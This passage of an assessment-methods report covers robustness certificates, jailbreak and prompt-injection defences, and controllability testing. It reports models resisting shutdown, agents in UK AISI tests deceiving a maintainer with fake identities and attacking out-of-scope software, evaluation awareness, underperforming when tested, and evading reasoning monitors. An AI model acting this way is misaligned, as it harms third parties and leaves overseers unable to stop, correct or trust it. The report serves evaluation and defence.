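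With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to R could change one value by about 163 steps out of 255, or 100 values by about 16 steps each.

The formula comes from the worst case. Cohen and colleagues show that, for the least favourable classifier consistent with p, a change of size d lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, the winner keeps at least 68% of the vote after a change of 0.4. Its guaranteed share falls to 50% at a change of 0.64, where the guarantee ends.

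Nobody can calculate the winner's exact probability for a large network, so the assessor estimates it from a sample. If 916 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "car", the assessor can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least about 0.9. The guarantee holds with the same 95% confidence, because an unlucky sample could have made p too high. An assessor who tested 1,000 images this way should allow for up to about 50 false certificates. Higher confidence requires more copies or a smaller radius. Adding copies extends the radius only slowly. Even if every copy got the same label, going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 would extend it only from about 1.37 to 1.72.

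Smoothing works with a network of any size or design, but the noise makes images harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of ImageNet photographs, and it was both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. To certify a radius of 3, they needed σ = 1, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44% and left 12% of images both correctly classified and certified at that radius. The certificate also applies only to the version that takes the vote. If a developer certifies that version but sells the plain classifier, perhaps because it needs one run per image instead of thousands, the guarantee does not cover the product.

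### From proof to assessment procedure

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out a three-step assessment procedure that uses formal methods. The assessor describes the system in a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a formal method, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

Most of the assessor's judgement goes into the second step. Under the standard, a *stability criterion* establishes whether an output stays the same across a whole domain of inputs, not just for a set of examples. The criterion "shall" state the domain, the range of outputs and the stability property expected. It doesn't have to include a pass mark, so a contract or sector profile would need to supply one. To compare two networks accurately, the assessor must use the same task, domain and objective for both.

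Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results that can fill in such a record. The network in this example sorts small pictures into ten classes.

| What the assessor records | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The network file and its hash |
| Domain | 10,000 test images, with every colour value free to change by up to 2 out of 255 |
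| Property | The network gives the correct label throughout the region around each image |
| Method | The verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image |
| Proven | 6,604 images |
| Inconclusive | 658 images |
| Failed | 2,738 images |

The network labelled 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, but it was provably robust on only 66.0%. If all the inconclusive cases were robust, the figure would be 72.6%. A baseline with a pass mark of 70% would therefore need a rule for counting inconclusive results to determine whether the network passed. Counting them as failures is safer, and it gives the developer a reason to build networks that are easier to verify.

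These are *local* guarantees, each covering the region around one test image. For new photographs, 66.0% is only a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and some doubt about whether the test images are representative. A *global* guarantee would cover every valid input. ISO/IEC notes that global properties are easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the assessor can state the valid range of each input.

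### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition is the best public measure of what the tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, including these:

| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
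| VGG16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Classifying small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| Vision transformers | Classifying small images | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A network's size alone is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems, for example, let the attacker change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, which are also transformers but often have billions of parameters. To make the vision transformers easier to verify, the benchmark's organisers reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component. These simplified models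 classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two graphics processors, which roughly halved the peak memory each one needed. In deeper networks, their method had to use interval bounds for some layers. In the deepest network tested, the resulting bounds were still sound, but they were off by more than 700, far too loose to prove anything useful. A second method stored the weights in pieces and assembled each layer only when needed, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds.

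Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT finished fourth but gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Rounding causes further problems, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. A counterexample very close to the limit can be valid on one machine and invalid on another. An assessor should therefore record the software versions, run a second verifier on important cases, and test both on problems with known answers. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

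### Why language models are harder

An assessor can define a small change to an image by how far each colour value moves, but text has no agreed equivalent. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning.

The safeNLP benchmark converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. It generates variations of a sentence and draws the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. A verifier must then prove that a classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers a small classifier, but not the language model that converts the sentences into numbers. An attacker's paraphrase might also fall outside the box.

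ISO/IEC suggests describing a domain of texts by a maximum sentence length. This makes the number of possible sentences finite, but a text can still contain any number of them. Limiting the length of the whole text would make the number of texts finite, but still hardly manageable. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that this number grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

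The output is also hard to specify, because "the answer is harmful" lacks the precision of "the label is not 'car'". A developer could use a second model to judge harm, but the proof would then establish only that this model never labels an answer harmful. Larger models take more computation to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks, so they are likely to return "unknown" more often.

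Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on model size, so several teams have adapted it to jailbreaks. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually instead of dropping to zero. It instead uses a probability that attacks fail, based on tests of known attacks. A new attack could behave differently, so the certificate has the same weakness as a fixed test suite.

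*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures distance by the number of changed tokens. The method randomly removes parts of the prompt from each copy. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps a random 20. If the attacker changes one token, it appears in 20% of the copies, so at most 20% of the votes can change. Three changed tokens affect about 49% of the copies, so a majority for refusal is guaranteed only if the model refused more than 99% of the copies of the original prompt. Four affect about 60%, so the method can no longer guarantee a majority.

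In tests on Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result is useful, but it measures robustness to known attacks and isn't part of the proof. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request as a story. It helps even less with MailAgent, because the attacker writes the entire email and there is no original to compare it with.

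An assessor should therefore ask what any "provable" defence proves. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a defence for any language model, including closed ones, and reports that it works against adaptive attacks. But the title of the MELON paper also called MELON a "provable defense", and adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues later beat it at least 76% of the time.

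### Proving properties of the software around an agent

Most of these difficulties disappear if the proof is about the ordinary code around the model. For MailAgent, the claim could be that no message goes to an address outside the approved list, whatever the model outputs. Because the proof allows for any output, the model's size doesn't matter, nobody has to define "harmful", and the guarantee holds even after a successful prompt injection.

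To prove the claim, an assessor would show that every route for sending mail passes through the same check, that the check accepts a message only if every recipient is on the list, and that the agent cannot edit the list. Suppose the check examines the "To" and "Cc" fields but not "Bcc". A test with 500 hostile emails might miss the gap if no attacker thought of using that field. A prover must cover every field, so it would return a message with an unlisted recipient in "Bcc" as a counterexample.

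*NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies the checks before the agent runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives definitions and verdicts on defences in a form that proof software can check. Rules can also cover sequences of actions and the movement of data, as *Agentao* (2026) discusses for high-stakes agents. For example, MailAgent could require the user's confirmation before sending an attachment if it has read a stranger's email in the same session.

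A proof is reliable only if it describes the system accurately. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) deals with one way the description can fail. Suppose MailAgent asks to write to "contact 12", the check approves the request, and someone changes that contact's address before the message leaves. The approved call was valid, but the email goes to a stranger. A proof that ignored the delay between approval and sending would be correct for its model of the software but wrong about the product. The assessor should therefore record the proof's assumptions next to the result and test the important ones on the running system.

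A model can also make bad decisions that a proven check allows. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) argues that tracing where each part of a tool call came from solves the problem of enforcement, and that the model's reasoning is then the main remaining limit. For example, the false payment instruction to the user's accountant would still go through. If the check traced the account number to a stranger's email, it could block the instruction, but it would also block a genuine invoice from a new supplier. Someone has to decide which error matters more, and red teaming is still needed to measure how often the model makes bad decisions that the rules allow.

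The approach works best for agents with a few well-defined tools. A developer can prove that a general assistant with a web browser visits only approved sites, but users may want it to visit sites that nobody has reviewed. A rule allowing it to visit any "safe" site would bring back the problem of defining "safe".

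## Measuring controllability

A proof that a rule in the code around an agent always holds doesn't show whether the agent will stop when told to, whether an engineer can take over halfway through a job, or whether the agent will keep to its task when it could take a shortcut outside it. Assessors test this by interrupting running agents and recording what agents do when breaking the rules would make the task easier.

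### States, transfers and costs

The international specification for controllability is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), intended mainly as guidance for designing and using AI systems. To control a system, a person or another external agent must observe its current state and be able to move it to a different one, such as from running to stopped. ISO/IEC divides this change, called a *state transition*, into a target, criteria, a process, effects and side effects.

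Side effects matter because the fastest stop isn't always the safest. If an engineer stops a coding agent halfway through rewriting a customer database, the agent may reach the target state immediately, but the half-rewritten database could do more damage than another minute of work. A requirement about stopping should therefore cover the state in which the agent leaves the systems it was changing, as well as how quickly it stops.

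In a *transfer of control*, a person takes over from the agent or hands the work back. ISO/IEC's ideal is a transfer within "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits" with minimal interruption to either side. "Reasonable", like "appropriate" in Article 15, gives an assessor no number to check against. Either side can also be unsure what the other is doing. An engineer may think the agent has paused when it is only waiting for a slow command to finish, and the agent may treat the engineer's edits as mistakes to repair.

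The topics in the first column below come from ISO/IEC. The measurements and results are illustrations for an invented agent, CodeAgent, that edits a company's software and runs commands on its computers.

| Topic in TS 8200 | Illustrative measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| State observability | Share of actions that appear in the agent's log | 11,880 of 12,000 (99%) |
| State transition | Time from stop command to last action | Median 1 second, longest 95 seconds |
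| Side effects | Stops that leave a file or database half-changed | 6 of 200 |
| Transfer of control | Time until an engineer can continue the job | Median 4 minutes |
| Cost of transfer | Work the engineer has to redo | Median 11 minutes |
| Uncertainty during transfer | Handovers in which the agent and the engineer edit the same file at once | 2 of 40 |

An assessor can't calculate the 99% from CodeAgent's log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions it missed. The total of 12,000 has to come from a separate record, such as one kept by the operating system. It also matters which 120 actions are missing. If they all came from the tool that deletes files, the log would omit actions that the engineer most needs to trace.

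In the slowest stop, CodeAgent halted after one second, but a test program it had started kept writing files for another 94 seconds. A developer who timed only the model's last message would have reported one second. The median also hides this case, so a pass mark should limit the slowest stops. A baseline could require CodeAgent and every program it has started to halt within five seconds. If an assessor stopped 300 separate tasks at random moments and every stop met the limit, the assessor could use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the share of late stops is below 1%.

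For verification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 separates functional from non-functional testing. In software engineering generally, a functional test checks that a feature works (the stop button stops the agent), and a non-functional test checks how well it works (within five seconds, even on a busy machine). TS 8200 also includes example documents for recording the results and a clause on *retrospective validation*. That term usually means judging a system from records of its past use. An assessor could read six months of CodeAgent's handover records to check whether engineers got control when they asked for it.

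Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) uses observability and controllability as criteria for responding to incidents. It warns that existing methods don't deal adequately with abnormal AI behaviour that people cannot control, and that organisations may suspend far more of their systems than necessary.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

CodeAgent's stop times would be of little use if the agent interfered with the stop command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research tested whether models do this. Thirteen leading models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a small program to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's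 o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

Palisade then added a sentence to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown. This reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade also tried placing the instructions in the system prompt, which may explain the difference.

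Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the experiment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
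| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also did not try to avoid shutdown in any of the more than 500 samples. Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment provides little evidence of a self-preservation drive, though it doesn't rule one out.

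The 7% in the first row looks worse than it is because Google DeepMind counted every response except immediate compliance as a failure, including saving work or looking at a file first. Palisade counted a failure only when a model succeeded in avoiding the shutdown. The 100% scores don't rule out failures. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%, and the team accepts that resistance could reappear if the test were modified.

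Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed the models had a survival motive. They don't think ambiguous instructions fully explain the resistance, because some models still resisted when Palisade gave them clear ones. They also argue that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so one successful prompt is little evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own.

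Thorstad also cautions that Palisade studied a single task in which nobody would come to harm, and that most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about catastrophic risk, which is Thorstad's subject. They matter less for a baseline, since an agent that keeps running because its instructions conflict has still failed to shut down. But the sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for assessors, because a developer could pass a shutdown test by choosing the instructions that work best and then sell the agent to customers who write their own. The baseline should therefore fix the test instructions, or require the assessor to try several versions and report the worst result.

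### Genuine and forged stop orders

An agent has good reason to ignore some stop orders, because an attacker could have planted them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates this caution from disobedience. The researchers cut a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert a stop order and have a model continue from there. The model can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or first check the order's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

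Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources: two benchmarks of software tasks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. With six wordings of the order and ten positions in each recording, this made 63,000 trials. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. They also ran the two benchmarks without any way to verify the order, and in a third test planted false stop orders in files and data that the agent reads. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

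| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a planted order, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
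| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, Gemini performs very well on genuine orders and very badly on planted ones, while Qwen does the reverse. Agents that anyone can switch off could pass a baseline that tested only genuine orders. A baseline should therefore set two limits, one on failures to obey genuine orders and one on obedience to planted ones. Testing the second limit would require more trials than were run here, because even Qwen's result of 0 out of 32 is compatible with a true obedience rate of about 9%.

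The signature check helped most models, but some still carried on after confirming that an order was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. In one case Kimi K3 verified the order and asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". On the two benchmarks, most failing models issued the next command without refusing the order, so a developer who counted only explicit refusals would miss most of the failures.

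Averages also hide the effect of wording. Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of SWE-chat trials overall, but in 18.2% of those with a plain request to stop now. Warnings that the token budget was nearly used up sometimes made models hurry, and Kimi K3 responded to one by writing that it needed to apply its fix quickly. An assessor who tested only one wording could easily pick one that the model obeys.

The test measures how a model answers a stop order, not whether a running process ends. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. All three sources involve software work, so the rates may not apply to an agent that runs a laboratory or a warehouse.

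The stop mechanism should therefore not depend on the model's cooperation. In Palisade's experiment, the models could alter the shutdown script. If the operating system ends the process and the agent cannot change that mechanism, an assessor can test the stop as ordinary code, like MailAgent's list of approved addresses. Testing how the model responds to a stop request is still worthwhile because a cooperative agent can leave its work in good order before the process ends.

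### What counts as a control incident

An agent can obey every stop order and still take actions nobody asked for. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined such failures in a list of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. According to the National Law Review, an *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' term for advanced AI.) Those policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A *near-miss* is an event that didn't become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk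 of one.

Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system and can cause harm that doesn't involve computers. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of machinery.

The definition excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do. If a hostile email makes MailAgent forward the user's inbox, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. The same applies when someone has deliberately built a hidden trigger into the model. If MailAgent forwarded the inbox to an online translation service because it had trouble with a letter in Polish, that would probably be a control incident.

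This distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies, but it makes incidents harder to count. The assessor has to establish why the agent acted as well as what it did, and a developer who prefers a low count of control incidents has a reason to blame an attacker. Assessors may also disagree about what counts as "significant" or "implicit". They would be more likely to agree if the operator had written down the agent's permitted actions in advance, and the practices call on operators to define each agent's security boundary and scope.

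Several of the practices could serve as tests. The National Law Review's summary includes running drills, keeping logs that the agent cannot alter, and replaying an incident to check that new controls would have caught it. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before they restart an agent. An assessor could watch a drill and time the shutdown. The practices also include working with independent external auditors, but all of them are voluntary.

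TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the document for focusing on the laboratories. The article's author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised agent actions at four laboratories between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He recommends collecting evidence from the logs of the systems that agents act on, because the agents don't write those logs. His company may benefit if more businesses worry about this, but the advice is sound. Those logs are also a way to find the actions missing from CodeAgent's log.

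### Unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's tests

The best-documented case so far comes from a UK AISI test of hacking ability, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 122 runs with seven models, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs.

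| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

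Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs overall and 21% of runs with Mythos 5. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16%, which is misleading because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The usual margin of error doesn't apply because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

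The conditions were unusual in that UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the intended scope. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task.

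UK AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence in trying to solve the challenge, with deception being one of the methods it found. On 23 October UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and draws wider lessons about oversight. Anthropic, which makes the model, has said it will also assess the transcripts.

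UK AISI then built a simulation to test for the same kind of behaviour without involving real people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The cyber classifiers were off in this test too. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

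The two older models never asked for permission first. Astra often did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that an agent must ask before a risky action therefore gives little protection unless a real person answers or the software treats anything except an explicit "yes" as a refusal.

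OpenAI reports that, across its own alignment tests, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A model can break fewer rules than another on average and still break more in one demanding scenario, so a baseline should specify the scenario as well as the limit.

These percentages apply to difficult hacking tasks without the usual filters, not to ordinary use, and UK AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. The rate for someone who uses the same model to write invoices could be thousands of times lower. Even that could still matter, since a rate 1,000 times lower than 8% would mean about 80 cases per million tasks. The tests show that the behaviour is possible, which is enough to justify the limits on network access and the monitoring during runs that UK AISI is introducing.

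### When the model knows it is a test

UK AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. UK AISI considers the main limitation of the simulated tests to be *simulation awareness*, the possibility that a model notices signs of a simulation and changes its behaviour. This is a form of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

If a model behaves better during tests than in real use, its measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose an agent ignores 5% of stop orders in real use but obeys every order when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, an assessor will measure a failure rate of 4%. If it recognises 90%, the assessor will measure 0.5%, and the agent will pass a limit of 1% even though its real failure rate is five times that. Running more trials would make the assessor more confident in the measured rate without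 correcting the error.

The bias can also go the other way, because a model that treats its situation as a game may break rules it would keep in real work. In Google DeepMind's basic version of the shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the cases where it failed to comply immediately. When it failed despite an advance warning, the share was 89%. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. An assessor who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

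In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI made an early measurement of how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be under evaluation. In one experimental run, the share of cases with such a mention rose from 2% to 20.6%. This method misses models that recognise a test without writing it down, and a mention doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

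The problem has since affected real assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026) is a dedicated benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness in frontier models.

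OpenAI tracks a related behaviour it calls *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It has also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to. Written reasoning may therefore become less dependable evidence of what a model has noticed.

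Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mainly weakens claims that the model never does something, since it may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. A model could also deliberately underperform when it recognizes a test of its abilities.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Biyani and colleagues do this by replaying real sessions. To check how well this worked, they had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test.

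| Source of the recording | Before the stop order | With the stop order |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SWE-chat (real sessions) | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The benchmark tasks looked like tests before anything unusual happened, whereas the real sessions did not look like tests until the stop order, which made many of them suspect. Even then, the judges were about as suspicious of these sessions, with a final score of 0.79, as they were of a separate set of genuine transcripts, which averaged 0.81. Stop orders that came later in a session raised less suspicion, with scores falling from 0.85 near the start to 0.74 near the end.

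This is encouraging, but the judges were not the models under test. A model trained on thousands of similar evaluations might detect something the judges missed. With replay, an assessor can use fresh sessions each time, so developers cannot train on the exact test. A baseline could require that the sessions be recorded after the model's training ended, and that independent judges score the replays no higher than they score real use.

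Realistic tests can harm people when an agent can act outside the test environment. UK AISI allowed internet access to approximate a real attacker's conditions, and the agents used it against real people. A simulated internet protects the public but gives a capable model more signs that it is in a test. Biyani and colleagues avoid the danger by blocking the commands the model proposes, which works because they only need its first response. A test of how an agent behaves over several days would need a convincing environment that responds to the agent's actions.

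### Evidence from inside the model

The other remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who found that changing a model's internal activations can weaken test-aware behaviour and make its outputs more like those in real use. An assessor could use this to check a test result. If an agent ignored 0.5% of stop orders in the ordinary test, but 4% after the assessor suppressed the activity associated with recognising tests, the ordinary result would be hard to trust.

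The assessor would need a control, because interfering with a model can also make it worse at following instructions. A random change of the same size could serve as the control. If it also raised the failure rate to 4%, the increase would be evidence of damage instead of concealment. If it left the rate at 0.5%, the case for concealment would be much stronger.

If the rate doesn't change, awareness may have had no effect on the behaviour, or the assessor may have suppressed the wrong activity. To tell these apart, the assessor could first try the method on a model trained to behave differently in tests and check that the method reveals the difference. If it does, a null result on another model would be more convincing, though a commercial model might represent the idea of being tested in another way.

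This kind of test is also subject to Seth and Sankarapu's audit gap, because it requires access to the model's internals. Developers can run the comparison and publish both rates, but an outside assessor who can only send messages to the model can't repeat it.

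## Testing a model against a capability threshold

Developers also test the most a model can do, to find out whether it has reached a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards, even if it has behaved well so far. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. (METR is a non-profit research group that tests AI models.)

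To apply a threshold, a developer turns its wording into tasks and tries to get the model's best performance on them, a step called *elicitation*. The results determine which safeguards the model needs.

### From a written threshold to a score

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up or automate AI research). The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, shows the steps most clearly for biology.

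A model is High in this category if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Testing this directly would mean helping novices to make a weapon, so OpenAI tests the model's knowledge of laboratory work instead. It assumes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge, the unwritten knowledge that scientists pick up through practice. The model answers four sets of questions. The score to reach is about that of an expert at the 80th percentile on three sets, and the score that the most common expert answers would get on the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge.

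| Question set | Questions | Mark to reach | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the mark on three of the four sets and therefore treats it as High. On the tacit knowledge set, that result depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and another 16 questions that Astra refused or didn't fully answer. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. The same approach here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's method gives an upper limit, which suits a test of dangerous ability because someone who gets past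 the refusals may get correct answers.

The assumption about novices is harder to check than the scores. A model may give the correct fix for a failed experiment but be unable to guide a beginner through it. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and accepts that studies in real laboratories may change it.

### How Astra reached the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one. It may be able to find unknown security flaws and develop working exploits of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it may be able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. (A hardened system has extra protections against attack.)

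On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first Critical model, and it released Astra two days later.

The evidence included benchmarks on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two tests below came from Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

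| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks with several steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

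None of these scores corresponds to a particular phrase in the threshold, but tests run by OpenAI's experts come closer. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could supervise for safety and confirm results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working browser exploit, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

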